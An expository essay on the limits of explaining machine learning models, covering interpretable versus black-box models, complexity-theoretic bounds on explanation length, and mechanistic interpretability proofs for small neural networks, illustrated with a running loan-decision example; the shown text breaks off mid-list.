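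In a study by Bell and colleagues, people looked at a drawing of a decision tree and had to name the most important feature. They tended to choose the one at the top, which isn't necessarily right. Income is at the top of the loan tree, so the refused applicant might conclude that the lender turned her down because of her income, even though it was the only feature that counted in her favour.

A lender who hands out the model also gives everyone the same explanation, even if it doesn't suit them. Sokol and Vogt would let a program do some of the reasoning by extracting a smaller explanation from the model. In a decision tree, for example, it could compare a person's endpoint with a neighbouring one that has a different result. The endpoint next to the applicant's differs only in collateral and leads to approval, so the program could tell her that she would have gotten the loan with collateral.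 This explanation comes after the decision, like those Rudin criticises, but it is true because it comes from the model itself and not from an imitation of it.

Rudin agrees that a logical model can be large while each explanation drawn from it is small, so she disagrees with Sokol and Vogt less than it first appears. Her objection to explaining a model with a second model that approximates it is compatible with their objection to the idea that a transparent model needs nothing added to it.

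### What a fully understood model leaves open

Someone who understands every line of the CORELS list still doesn't know why it has three rules. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to correct at least 1 percent of the training cases to earn its place. Employment doesn't appear in the list, for example, but this doesn't prove that it has nothing to do with arrests. It may not have been among the features on offer, or a rule about it may have helped by only half a percent. Neither λ nor the Florida records are part of the finished model.

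Researchers can understand the training of some white-box models better than that of neural networks. CORELS proves that no other rule list scores better on its measure, which took less than a minute for the Broward County data. Lipton notes that training a linear model also provably arrives at a unique solution, while researchers can't guarantee in advance that the training methods for deep networks will work on a new problem. But such a proof only guarantees that the model is the best fit to a particular collection of data.

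A reader can also misinterpret the numbers in a readable model. In one of Lipton's examples, a linear model predicts flu risk from features that include whether a person has been vaccinated. The weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. If it leaves these out, vaccination may partly indicate that a person is vulnerable. A reader could then do all the arithmetic correctly and still wrongly conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

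The loan formula doesn't define its features either. It uses a 1 for high debt, but doesn't specify how much debt is high or whether a mortgage counts. The applicant would need to know both to dispute her 1.

Finally, a model can be easy to understand and still be wrong about the world. Lipton describes a model, reported by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Hospitals had presumably treated these patients more aggressively, so more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care might have given asthmatic patients low priority. Being able to read such a model is very useful, because a doctor would notice that the asthma figure made no sense. But the doctor would need medical knowledge to notice this, since the model contains only the pattern in the records.

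### Do white-box models cost accuracy?

Even if white-box models are easier to check, a lender may hesitate to use one that makes worse predictions. Rudin calls it a myth that more interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. A chart of this trade-off from DARPA, the American defence research agency, had no data behind it and no units on its axes. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data differed by at most 1 percent. Interpreting the results helped the team find mistakes in the data and in their assumptions, and fixing these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have.

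Rudin's claim is mainly about data that come in tables with meaningful columns, like loan applications. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) tested it on 20 such datasets in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*. They compared seven common machine learning models with seven generalised additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the results, so a reader can look at one curve at a time. After 68,500 runs, they found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

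A readable form can still make a model less accurate. Suppose the loan model's decisions were always right. No additive model with a cut-off could reproduce all of them, because collateral matters only when debt is high. The best one gets 15 of the 16 combinations right. For example, it could give 2 points each for good income and history and 1 each for low debt and collateral, then approve totals of at least 3. It would wrongly approve applicants with good income and history, high debt and no collateral. Whether this matters depends on how many such people apply, so it needs testing on real data.

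The choice of white-box method also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 of them on 216 tabular datasets. When the task was to predict a number, the methods ranked fairly consistently, with explainable boosting machines (a kind of additive model) and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula that fits the data) at the top. When the task was to choose between two classes, as in approving or refusing a loan, no method was reliably better than the others, and the characteristics of a dataset didn't help to predict which would do best. A lender that tries one white-box method and finds it inaccurate has therefore learned little about the rest. Methods that search for especially short models also took much longer to train.

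For text, there is clearer evidence that using a white-box model reduces accuracy. *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021) found that logistic regression, a simple linear method, was less accurate than a neural network called BigBird but had substantially better explanations. Language models have become far more capable since then, so the accuracy gap is probably larger now for most tasks that involve understanding text.

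Rudin acknowledges that deep learning is much better than older methods at recognising images, but maintains that researchers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. This claim relies on a broad definition of an interpretable model, which includes any model whose form is restricted in a way that makes it useful to someone. A network that meets this definition might compare parts of a photograph with familiar examples but calculate the similarities in ways that nobody can follow. It would keep its accuracy, but it would not be a complete explanation of itself in the way the three-rule list is.

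Rudin proposes forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. A lender, for example, would have to show how much more accurate its black box was than a model its customers could read.

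## Must an explanation shorter than the model be wrong somewhere?

Rudin's argument that an explanation of a black box "must be wrong" somewhere has a mathematical counterpart that starts with counting. Four yes-or-no features distinguish 16 kinds of applicant. A lender could approve or refuse each kind independently, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible decision rules. Suppose each rule's description is a string of bits (0s and 1s). Only 32,767 strings have 14 bits or fewer, and each can describe at most one rule, so more than half of the rules need a longer description. Listing all 16 decisions in a fixed order takes 16 bits, so any system of descriptions saves at most one bit for most rules.

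With 20 features, the full list contains 1,048,576 decisions. By the same counting argument, fewer than one rule in a thousand has a description more than 10 bits shorter than the list.

Lenders don't pick their rules at random, though. One sentence can describe all of the loan model's decisions, and it still could if the lender recorded 16 more features and ignored them. Counting the possible models shows that most have no short exact explanation, but it doesn't show whether a particular model has one.

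### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a particular model is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the same output as the model for every input. The choice of programming language makes only a limited difference, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language to another. For a model as small as the loan model, the translator could easily be longer than the program, so the measure is useful only for large models.

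A model's complexity is different from its number of parameters. One line of code can generate a trillion parameters if they all equal 0.5. A more realistic example is a network that learns Go entirely by playing against itself. Its parameters may fill gigabytes, but if the training is exactly repeatable, the rules of Go, the training code and the random seed determine every one of them. A program of perhaps a few thousand lines is then a complete description of the network, though a Go player would learn almost nothing from it about why the network chose a particular move.

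Writing out the parameters therefore gives only an upper limit on a model's complexity, and no method can calculate the true figure for every model. In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, de Rooij and Vitányi estimate the complexity of data such as images with ordinary compression software. This also gives an upper limit, because one program may miss a pattern that another would find.

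### How wrong a short explanation has to be

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses Kolmogorov complexity to define the best that an explanation of a given length can do. An explanation here is any function g that approximates the model f. For each length k, Rao takes the smallest error that any sufficiently simple function achieves:

ε(k) = the smallest error of any g with K(g) ≤ k

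where K(g) is the complexity of g. The error can be either the largest gap between the two outputs on any input or the average gap over the inputs that occur. Allowing more length never makes the best error worse. The error reaches zero by the time k equals the model's own complexity, because the model then qualifies as its own explanation.

Rao's complexity gap theorem states that any explanation significantly simpler than the model differs from it on at least one input. The model's complexity is defined as the length of the shortest program that computes it. If a simpler explanation agreed with the model on every input, its program would compute the model and be shorter than the shortest one, which is a contradiction.

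The theorem supports Rudin, with the qualification that it compares the explanation with the shortest program for the model, not with the parameter files a company stores. An explanation can be a tiny fraction of the size of those files and still be right about every input.

The theorem also doesn't show that the error is large. Rao's lower bound on the worst-case error is only the smallest possible change to a single output. For a yes-or-no model, this means at least one wrong decision somewhere, whether the explanation is a thousand or a billion bits too short.

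Rao also states the result for average error, but the proof fails for it. Suppose a lender's model has 21 yes-or-no features, one of which records whether the applicant is a child. Children never apply. The model approves every adult and follows a random table for the 1,048,576 combinations that describe children, which makes its complexity about a million bits. Yet the explanation "approve everyone" has an average error of zero, because it is right about everyone who applies.

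Rao's proof assumes that a simplified model, plus corrections to its outputs for the inputs that never occur, could describe the original in fewer bits than its complexity allows. In this example the corrections take about a million bits, so there is no contradiction. The theorem therefore holds for worst-case error, or for average error when every input sometimes occurs. Even then, the average error may be tiny. If one application in a million came from a child, "approve everyone" would be wrong about roughly one application in two million.

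### How the error falls as length grows

A random table is the hardest kind of model to summarise. Rao claims that an explanation of such a table almost certainly gets at least a quarter of the rows wrong unless it is nearly as long as the table. This is too pessimistic, and the proof establishes that error rate only for explanations up to about 18 percent of the table's length.

The correct figure follows from a formula in Vereshchagin and Vitányi's earlier paper, *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*. There are 2^N possible tables with N yes-or-no rows. Each one matches roughly 2^(0.81N) others on at least three-quarters of the rows. About 2^(0.19N) well-chosen tables are therefore enough to include a match this close for every possible table, and specifying one of them takes only 0.19N bits. The same calculation gives the figures in the other rows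 below.

| Share of rows the explanation gets right | Length needed, as a share of the full table |
|---|---|
| 50% | Almost none |
| 75% | 19% |
| 89% | 50% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 100% | 100% |

A one-rule explanation, either "always approve" or "always refuse", is right for at least half of the rows. Getting the last few percent right takes a much longer explanation.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi had defined the same curve of best error against length for individual pieces of data, in the theory of lossy compression. Software that compresses a sound file, for example, can drop frequencies that people can't hear, and their loss adds little to the measured error. Measuring the error of an explanation likewise requires deciding which of the model's outputs matter, and how long the explanation must be depends on that decision.

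Rao also concludes that longer explanations bring diminishing returns, which would justify stopping at the simplest explanation with an acceptable error. But the theorem behind this advice applies only beyond some unspecified length. It doesn't support the advice, because it is satisfied by any length past the model's own complexity, where the error is already zero. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that the curve of error against length for an individual object can take roughly any shape. For example, a model that scrambles its inputs with a secret key may look like a coin toss until the explanation includes the whole key.

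*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) applies the idea to single predictions. The length of an explanation is the number of features it keeps, and its error is the expected change in the output when the remaining features vary at random. For the refused applicant in the loan model, the error is the chance that the decision changes, with all combinations of feature values equally likely. If the explanation keeps none of her features, the chance is 56 percent. Keeping any one of her history, debt or lack of collateral reduces it to 37.5 percent, and keeping both debt and lack of collateral reduces it to zero. The second feature therefore removes twice as much error as the first, so a lender who stopped at one feature because they expected diminishing returns would stop too early.

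### Smooth models and small neighbourhoods

The outputs of models with numerical features often change gradually, which makes these models easier to summarise than random tables. Rao considers models whose output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1. One way to explain such a model is to divide the input space into a grid and record one output for each cell. If L is 1 and the explanation may be off by 0.1, four features require 10 divisions each, or 10,000 cells. A hundred features require 50 divisions each, or about 10¹⁷⁰ cells.

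This calculation proves that an explanation of that length exists, but it doesn't rule out a shorter one. Rao's second theorem is meant to do that by giving a minimum error for short explanations of any such model. The theorem is false for a lender's model that gives everyone the same score, because that model meets the smoothness condition for any L and one line describes it exactly. A minimum of this kind can hold only for the most irregular smooth models.

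If a model has 1,000 features but the data lie on a 10-dimensional surface within the feature space, the grid needs to cover only that surface. The number of cells then grows with the tenth power of the required precision rather than the thousandth. This upper limit on the number of cells guarantees that a comparatively short explanation exists.

Rao argues that local explanations can be much shorter still. They never need to be longer than global ones, because an explanation that is accurate everywhere is also accurate near one applicant. But Rao also claims that their length grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, where r is the radius of the neighbourhood and δ the permitted error. This holds when the neighbourhood is so small that the output barely changes, because a single number is then enough. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao divides the region into small pieces and assumes a program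 that returns the right value for each piece, but doesn't count the bits needed to store those values.

In the case Rao does prove, the explanation is the model's own prediction. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) use this as their example of a useless explanation in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. "Your score is −1 because your score is −1" is very short and perfectly faithful to the loan model, but the applicant already knew it.

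### Accurate answers and faithful explanations

Suzuki and Wang (May 2026) extend this kind of argument to models that produce their output partly by chance, such as chatbots and image generators. They conclude that if the environment is complex and the model performs well, an explanation can't be both short and completely faithful. They require the explanation to be short because people can't understand one that is too long to read.

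Their definition of complete faithfulness is strict. A fixed program must be able to take the explanation of the model's behaviour on a prompt and calculate, to any desired precision, the probability that the model gives to each possible answer. For every prompt and answer, the result is

S + Ln + 2 log₂(Ln + 1) ≥ C + c

Here n is the number of characters in the explanation and L is the number of bits per character, which is 7 for ASCII, the basic set of English letters and symbols. C is the answer's complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it from the prompt. S is the answer's surprisal under the model, which is 10 bits if the model gave the answer a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰. The constant c depends on the program that interprets explanations, but not on the model or the prompt.

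The proof uses the explanation to compress the answer. Anyone who knows the model's probabilities can assign short codes to likely answers and long codes to unlikely ones, so that each code is only a few bits longer than the answer's surprise. The explanation, the code and a fixed decoder together form a program that produces the answer, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program. The logarithm accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

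Suppose an answer has a complexity of 10,000 bits and its surprisal under the model is 2,000 bits. The explanation must supply the other 8,000. If we ignore the constant, the logarithmic term accounts for about 26 of these, and the rest require about 1,140 ASCII characters, or roughly 200 words.

Most people could read 200 words in a minute. An answer's complexity can't be much greater than its length, so for a single prompt the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the answer, although the shortest faithful explanation may be far longer. Suzuki and Wang point out that an explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long as the explanation for any one prompt, but this alone adds little.

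Treating a long list of prompts as one prompt gives a stronger result. Suppose a model correctly answers a million unrelated questions with near certainty, and each answer is one of about a million equally plausible possibilities, so it carries about 20 bits. A completely faithful explanation of the model must contain about 20 million bits, because facts with no pattern can't be compressed. That is about 2.9 million characters, enough to fill several long books.

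The parameters are longer still. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a person reading day and night for a year would get through about 4 billion bits of English text. A language model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, normally takes up 16 billion bits, so reading it at that rate would take four years. But the inequality doesn't show that the shortest faithful explanation is anywhere near that long.

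### When the inequality requires nothing

Whether the inequality restricts an explanation depends on why the answers are complex. Imagine two prompts whose answers are strings of 10,000 random bits. The first asks for the results of 10,000 new coin tosses. A perfect model gives every string the same probability, so each answer's surprise is 10,000 bits, which already accounts for its complexity. "All strings are equally likely" is therefore a short and completely faithful explanation.

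The second prompt asks for one particular string that somebody generated years ago. A perfect model has memorised it, so the model's surprise S is zero. The explanation has to supply all 10,000 bits, which takes about 1,425 characters. Suzuki and Wang use an example of this kind in their Proposition 7 to prove that the complexity of an answer can exceed its unpredictability by any amount. They need this gap because no model's average surprise can be lower than the unpredictability of the answers. If complexity and unpredictability were always equal, the inequality would place no limit on the length of explanations.

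Real language falls somewhere between these examples. Much of the complexity of an ordinary answer comes from choosing among many acceptable wordings, which is like the coin tosses, while names, dates and facts are more like the memorised string. Proposition 7 shows that a large gap is possible, but not that ordinary text has one. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can calculate the complexity of a realistic environment. They hypothesise that it is high, citing as evidence that programs did not write convincing text until they became very large.

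They also show that a simple model can perform well even when the pattern of answers is very complex. In the cases they construct, a model with a far shorter description comes as close as one likes to the best possible performance, because the pattern's complexity comes from small details that hardly affect the average score.

### Short texts that people can't read

Theorems about length say little about understanding, because people find some short texts harder to use than long ones. In ASCII, the one-sentence loan rule takes 588 bits. A list of the same 16 decisions, with the features in the order income, history, debt and collateral, takes 16:

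0000110111011101

The list is a complete explanation of the decisions by Gilpin's definition, and it is less than a thirtieth as long. But someone who wanted to know how the lender treats debt would learn it much faster from the sentence.

Suzuki and Wang accept that shortness doesn't guarantee understanding and claim only that it is necessary. Whether it is necessary depends on what the reader needs to do. A telephone directory has no short exact summary, and hardly anyone could memorise it, but anyone can use it to find a number. Suzuki and Wang respond more convincingly to the objection that a long text may be easy because it is repetitive. A text that repeats "01" a million times has a very short equivalent, so it is no exception to their rule.

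Readers also bring their own knowledge to an explanation. A sentence like "the model treats a mortgage as high debt" is short only because the reader knows what a mortgage is. The constant c in the inequality allows for this knowledge, because the program that interprets explanations may already contain a great deal of information. If it contained an encyclopedia, an explanation could refer to an entry by number without violating the inequality. Nobody knows how large c would be for a human reader.

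Günther and colleagues show that how informative an explanation is depends on what people already know about the model. They compare the set of models that would fit the prediction with the smaller set that would also fit the explanation. They call an explanation informative if the second set is less complex, measured by how well its members can match random labels. Suppose the explanation is the slope of the model's output at one input. Someone who knows that the model is linear can work out the whole model from the prediction and the slope. Someone who knows only that the output changes smoothly learns nothing useful, because a model could have that slope in a tiny region and behave in any smooth way elsewhere. They prove similar results for other methods, for example that SHAP values and anchors are uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones.

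The loan applicant is in a similar position. The lender tells her that it refused her and that collateral would have changed the decision. If she knows nothing else about the model, she learns the decisions for two of the 16 combinations. If she also knows that a good mark never hurts an applicant, she can work out that someone with her problems and no steady income would be refused too, and that anyone with a steady income and collateral would be approved, whatever their history and debt. The same explanation then gives her the decisions for six combinations.

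### Can a law ask for the impossible?

Rao applies the mathematics to regulation and concludes that no framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible explanation error all at once. Rao argues that a model with unrestricted capabilities can be arbitrarily complex, and so can be too complex for a person to grasp. Any explanation simple enough for a person would then contain errors, which Rao claims eventually stop being negligible as the model becomes more complex.

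The last step doesn't follow, because the minimum error described earlier is one changed output, however complex the model is. If the lender added a million arbitrary exceptions to its rule, each for a kind of applicant who almost never appears, the model would become far more complex, but the one-sentence explanation would stay almost perfectly accurate. A regulator who tolerated not even one such mistake would be asking for the impossible, but most people would consider an error that rare negligible.

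A model can also be capable without being complex. The Go network described above may play better than any human, although a fairly short program determines all its moves. A problem with Rao's measure is that this network might count as interpretable under it.

A weaker version of the claim is correct. For any model and any permitted error, there is a shortest explanation that meets the standard, and no one could obey a law that demanded a shorter one. Rao recommends that regulators state both the length and the error they will accept, and set different standards for different purposes. This seems sensible if they also specify which inputs count and whether the error is an average or a worst case, because a lender could easily meet one of these standards and be unable to meet another with the same model.

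Rao suggests that existing laws may already contain contradictions, citing as one example the AI Act's demand for both transparency and accuracy. But the act, as Rao quotes it, requires only transparency "sufficient" for users to interpret the system's output, and the EU's highest court has asked for concise, intelligible information, not a replica of the model. Neither requires an explanation that predicts every output, so Suzuki and Wang's inequality, which covers only completely faithful explanations, doesn't apply. They recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and designing regulation on the assumption that explanations will remain incomplete.

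Günther and colleagues doubt that today's local explanations of complex models could satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act, because even a true explanation of one decision may reveal nothing reliable about the model. They suggest that companies add a guarantee, for instance that the model is simple in some specified way or that the explanation also holds for similar cases. In the applicant's case, a guarantee that good marks never count against an applicant would take one more sentence and triple the number of decisions she could predict.

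## Can a small neural network be explained completely?

A network's parameters can fill many pages even when the rule it follows fits in a sentence. The field of mechanistic interpretability reverse engineers networks, replacing the list of weights with a description of the algorithm they carry out.

A network with a single ReLU unit could compute the loan formula, because D(1 − C) equals ReLU(D − C) when the features are yes-or-no. But training rarely produces round numbers. Suppose the lender trained a network and got this:

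Score = 2.03I + 1.98H − 3.05 × ReLU(0.99D − 1.02C)

A reverse engineer would describe the algorithm as 2 points for each good mark, minus 3 for high debt without collateral. This is roughly right, but it is wrong about three of the 16 kinds of applicant, those with a clean history, no steady income and no debt penalty. It gives them 2 points, while the network gives them 1.98, just short of the cut-off. Even when an explanation looks right, someone has to measure how much the rounding affects the network's decisions.

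### Addition on a circle

The best-known reverse-engineered network adds two numbers modulo 113. Modular addition works like a clock, on which five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that had learned to do this from examples. It takes two numbers, a and b, and gives a score to every possible answer c from 0 to 112. They found an algorithm with four steps:

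1. Place a and b on a circle by storing the cosine and sine of the angles 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113. The network does this for a few different whole numbers k.
2. Combine these to get the cosine and sine of the two angles' sum, using cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching rule for sines.
3. For each c, compute cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer.
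4. Add up the results for the different values of k.

The last step is needed because, with only one k, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, hardly less than the right one. Different wrong answers come close for each k, so the sum separates them from the right answer much more clearly.

This account left a gap at step 2, because ReLU units can't multiply directly. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) reports a later finding by Yip and colleagues that the ReLU units in such networks integrate numerically. Each unit supplies one thin slice of the area under a curve, and the slices add up to roughly the cosine the network needs.

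Other networks learn a different algorithm for the same task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) describes networks that average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The average lies closer to the centre when the two points are far apart, so the scores depend on the difference between a and b as well as their sum. A correct explanation of one trained network may therefore be wrong about another that gives the same answers.

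### Turning an explanation into a proof

Nanda's account is convincing, but it doesn't include a numerical measure of its completeness. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes obtaining such a measure by using the explanation to prove that the network is accurate. People who understand how a network works should be able to guarantee its accuracy without running it on every input.

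Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks answered correctly for 99.92 percent of the roughly 16.8 million possible lists. By my count from the published dimensions, each network has about 8,300 parameters.

The networks all work in much the same way. Each takes a weighted average over the four numbers, and raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number dominates unless another is close to it. The network then copies the dominant number to its output. The order of the numbers has little effect. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest number is that small in only about 0.01 percent of lists.

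To turn this into a proof, Gross and colleagues write a program that calculates a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, and they prove that the bound holds for any weights. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof, so the proof's length is roughly the amount of computing the program does. A good explanation should give a short proof and a bound close to the true accuracy.

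At one extreme, a proof that the network is right at least 0 percent of the time takes no work and is useless. At the other, a brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million lists, which gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the network works.

One intermediate proof relies on the network taking a weighted average, which means that a mixture of distracting numbers can't cause more error than the worst of them alone. To show that the network handles the list 20, 35, 50, 12, the program only has to check simpler lists with the same largest number and the same last number, in which every other entry is 50, 12 or one repeated distractor, either 20 or 35. It therefore considers combinations of three numbers instead of four, so Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic. In sub-cubic proofs, the program considers only pairs, because it groups small numbers together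 and assumes the worst about each group.

The table gives averages for the 151 networks, with the last two columns rounded to powers of two.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.9% | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |
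| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention weights | 67.5% | 4 million | 4,000 |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on the error | 31.6% | 2 million | 4,000 |

The cubic proof guarantees an accuracy less than 5 percentage points below the brute-force figure and takes about four million times less computing. The difference in computing grows with the length of the list. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 10²¹ times as much computing as training the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees at least 88.4 percent accuracy, compared with an estimated true accuracy of 99.5 percent.

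### Counting what an explanation leaves open

The last column, unexplained dimensionality, measures how much understanding each proof uses. It is the number of free numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming the structure the explanation describes is correct.

If we know nothing about how the loan model computes its scores, we need 16 numbers to describe it, one for each combination of features. If we know that income and history each contribute separately, and that debt and collateral act together, we need eight: two for income, two for history and four for the pair. If we know that the formula is aI + bH − cD(1 − C), we need only three numbers, a, b and c. A brute-force description of a transformer is likewise a table, with 64 scores for each of 16.8 million lists, or 1.1 billion numbers.

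Even the proofs that use the most understanding of the network leave about 4,000 dimensions unexplained. That is a lot for a network with 8,300 parameters, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because the proofs multiply some of its matrices together and count the entries of the result. Much of what remains unexplained is in the copying step. Gross and colleagues know that the network copies the dominant number, but they couldn't find a short account of how its weights do this, so their proofs have to check the entries one by one.

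### Why small errors loosen the guarantee

Proofs that use more of the explanation are generally shorter but give weaker guarantees, because an explanation simplifies the network and a proof has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

Suppose the lender's network also contains 100 tiny terms that nobody understands, each adding or subtracting 0.01 points. If their signs are unrelated, they will usually cancel to a total of about 0.1. But a proof has to allow for the case where they all add, for a total of 1. An applicant with both good marks, high debt and no collateral scores 1, and another point would take her to the cut-off. The proof could no longer guarantee that the lender refuses her, although the refusal is almost certain.

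The problem gets worse when errors pass through several steps. In the transformers, a product of four matrices determines how much weight each number gets. A simple approximation of the whole product has a small error. But if Gross and colleagues approximate each matrix separately and assume that the errors combine in the worst way, their limit on the total error is orders of magnitude too large, which makes the guarantee worthless. Multiplying the matrices out would avoid this but make the proof longer.

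A guarantee can also be weak because it combines worst cases that cannot occur together. When two parts of a calculation depend on the same number, a program that takes the worst case for each part separately may assume that this number is 3 in one part and 60 in the other. Gross and colleagues noticed that one such part depended on almost nothing except the shared number, so they moved its average into the other part before taking the worst cases. This raised the sub-cubic guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 percent with about the same amount of computation.

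### Explanations that failed the test

Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of the same networks. The networks had learned to combine permutations of five objects, or ways of rearranging them. There are 120 permutations, which make 14,400 ordered pairs. For each pair, the network must output the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. Modular addition is a simpler task of the same mathematical type.

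Two groups had already proposed conflicting explanations of such networks. Chughtai and colleagues thought the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues thought its units sort rearrangements into classes, such as all those that move the first object to third place.

Wu and colleagues found a structure that both had missed. The matrices map a small set of vectors onto each other, much as turning a tetrahedron moves its corners onto each other. This gives an idealised network so symmetrical that running it once shows whether it is right about all 14,400 pairs. The proof then establishes a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised one's. If the right answer leads by 10 points in the idealised network, and the difference can reduce that lead by at most 8, the real network must also be right.

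They tested the explanations on 100 trained networks. The proof based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for roughly half. Stander's explanation gave a guarantee of 0 percent for every network, and Chughtai's did not explain what the ReLU units do.

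Wu and colleagues inspected the networks for which their proof failed and found that many really did differ from their explanation. Some lacked units for some pairs of vectors. Yet all 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier groups had described. Those descriptions were correct but left out too much to show why the networks gave the right answers.

Ablation and similar experiments had not revealed this. Stander and colleagues had altered parts of a network and obtained results consistent with their explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments on a network that the explanation could not fit, and the results were still consistent with it. A tight guarantee is much stronger evidence for an explanation. A guarantee of 0 percent is weaker evidence against one, because the proof may rest on needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

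### Making networks easier to prove things about

In episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Gross described projects that fine-tune networks (train them a little further) to suppress the noise that proofs can't handle. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists a forthcoming paper by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross on this approach of fine-tuning networks to match their interpretations. A lender could do something similar by rounding 1.98 up to 2. The explanation would then be exact, but only for the new model, and three kinds of applicant would get a different decision.

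Another obstacle is that people have to write a proof by hand for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a general recipe that starts from a crosscoder, which describes the activity in many layers of a network as a mixture of patterns from one shared list. The recipe gives meaningful limits on the error within a single layer, but it can't yet guarantee anything useful about a whole language model, even one with only 33 million parameters that writes simple stories.

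Much of the error comes from patterns that interact inside the same unit. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest pattern accounts for about 30 percent of the activity reaching a unit. Training the crosscoder to avoid interactions raised that share to 60 percent, and it still reproduced the network's activity almost as well. Unlike fine-tuning, this training changes only the explanation, not the network.

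### Counting surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), Jacob Hilton argues that proof is too strict a standard because it is so hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though that is the obvious estimate. ARC would let an explanation assume that the parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. Such a heuristic explanation gives a best estimate, which may change when someone finds more structure.

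ARC's surprise accounting is a way to judge how good an explanation is without a proof. It adds two quantities, both measured in bits. The first is how surprising the explanation itself is, meaning how many things had to turn out a certain way for it to work. The second is how surprising the behaviour remains once someone has the explanation. A lower total means a better explanation.

Suppose the loan model refuses all four kinds of applicant with high debt and no collateral. Without an explanation, each refusal is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit, so the total surprise is 4 bits. We could explain the refusals by checking that the weights for income and history are both positive and that their sum minus the penalty is below the cut-off. These three checks take 3 bits and leave no surprise, so the total is 3 bits. The reduction is small here, but with ten good marks instead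 of two, there would be 1,024 kinds of applicant and only 11 checks.

ARC gives the example of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes-or-no inputs. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. (This is an electronic kind of circuit, not a part of a neural network.)

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
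| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which usually outputs TRUE | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With the last observation, we can see that one half always outputs the opposite of the other, so the final OR gate always receives one TRUE. Before this, the pattern of NOT gates seemed almost worthless, since it took 15 bits to describe and saved about 15. A partial explanation can score badly even when it is an essential step towards a complete one. This is another reason not to dismiss the earlier work on permutations because its guarantees were 0 percent.

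Surprise accounting also offers a standard for when to stop searching. ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of selection, such as a network's training, that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. For a network that has memorised unrelated facts, a table of those facts may be the best explanation available.

### Ten parameters, then 32, then 432

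In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* introduced a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as a challenge to anyone hoping to understand networks fully. ARC had worked longest on networks that process a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest of these has 10 parameters and reads only two numbers, so it simply has to pick the smaller one. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. Its possible inputs fall into six regions, and in each region it compares a multiple of the first number with a multiple of the second. ARC explained its accuracy with three sets of checks:

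- the signs of the 10 parameters, and whether each of four of them is larger or smaller than 1 (14 bits)
- which of the two multiples is larger in four of the regions (4 bits)
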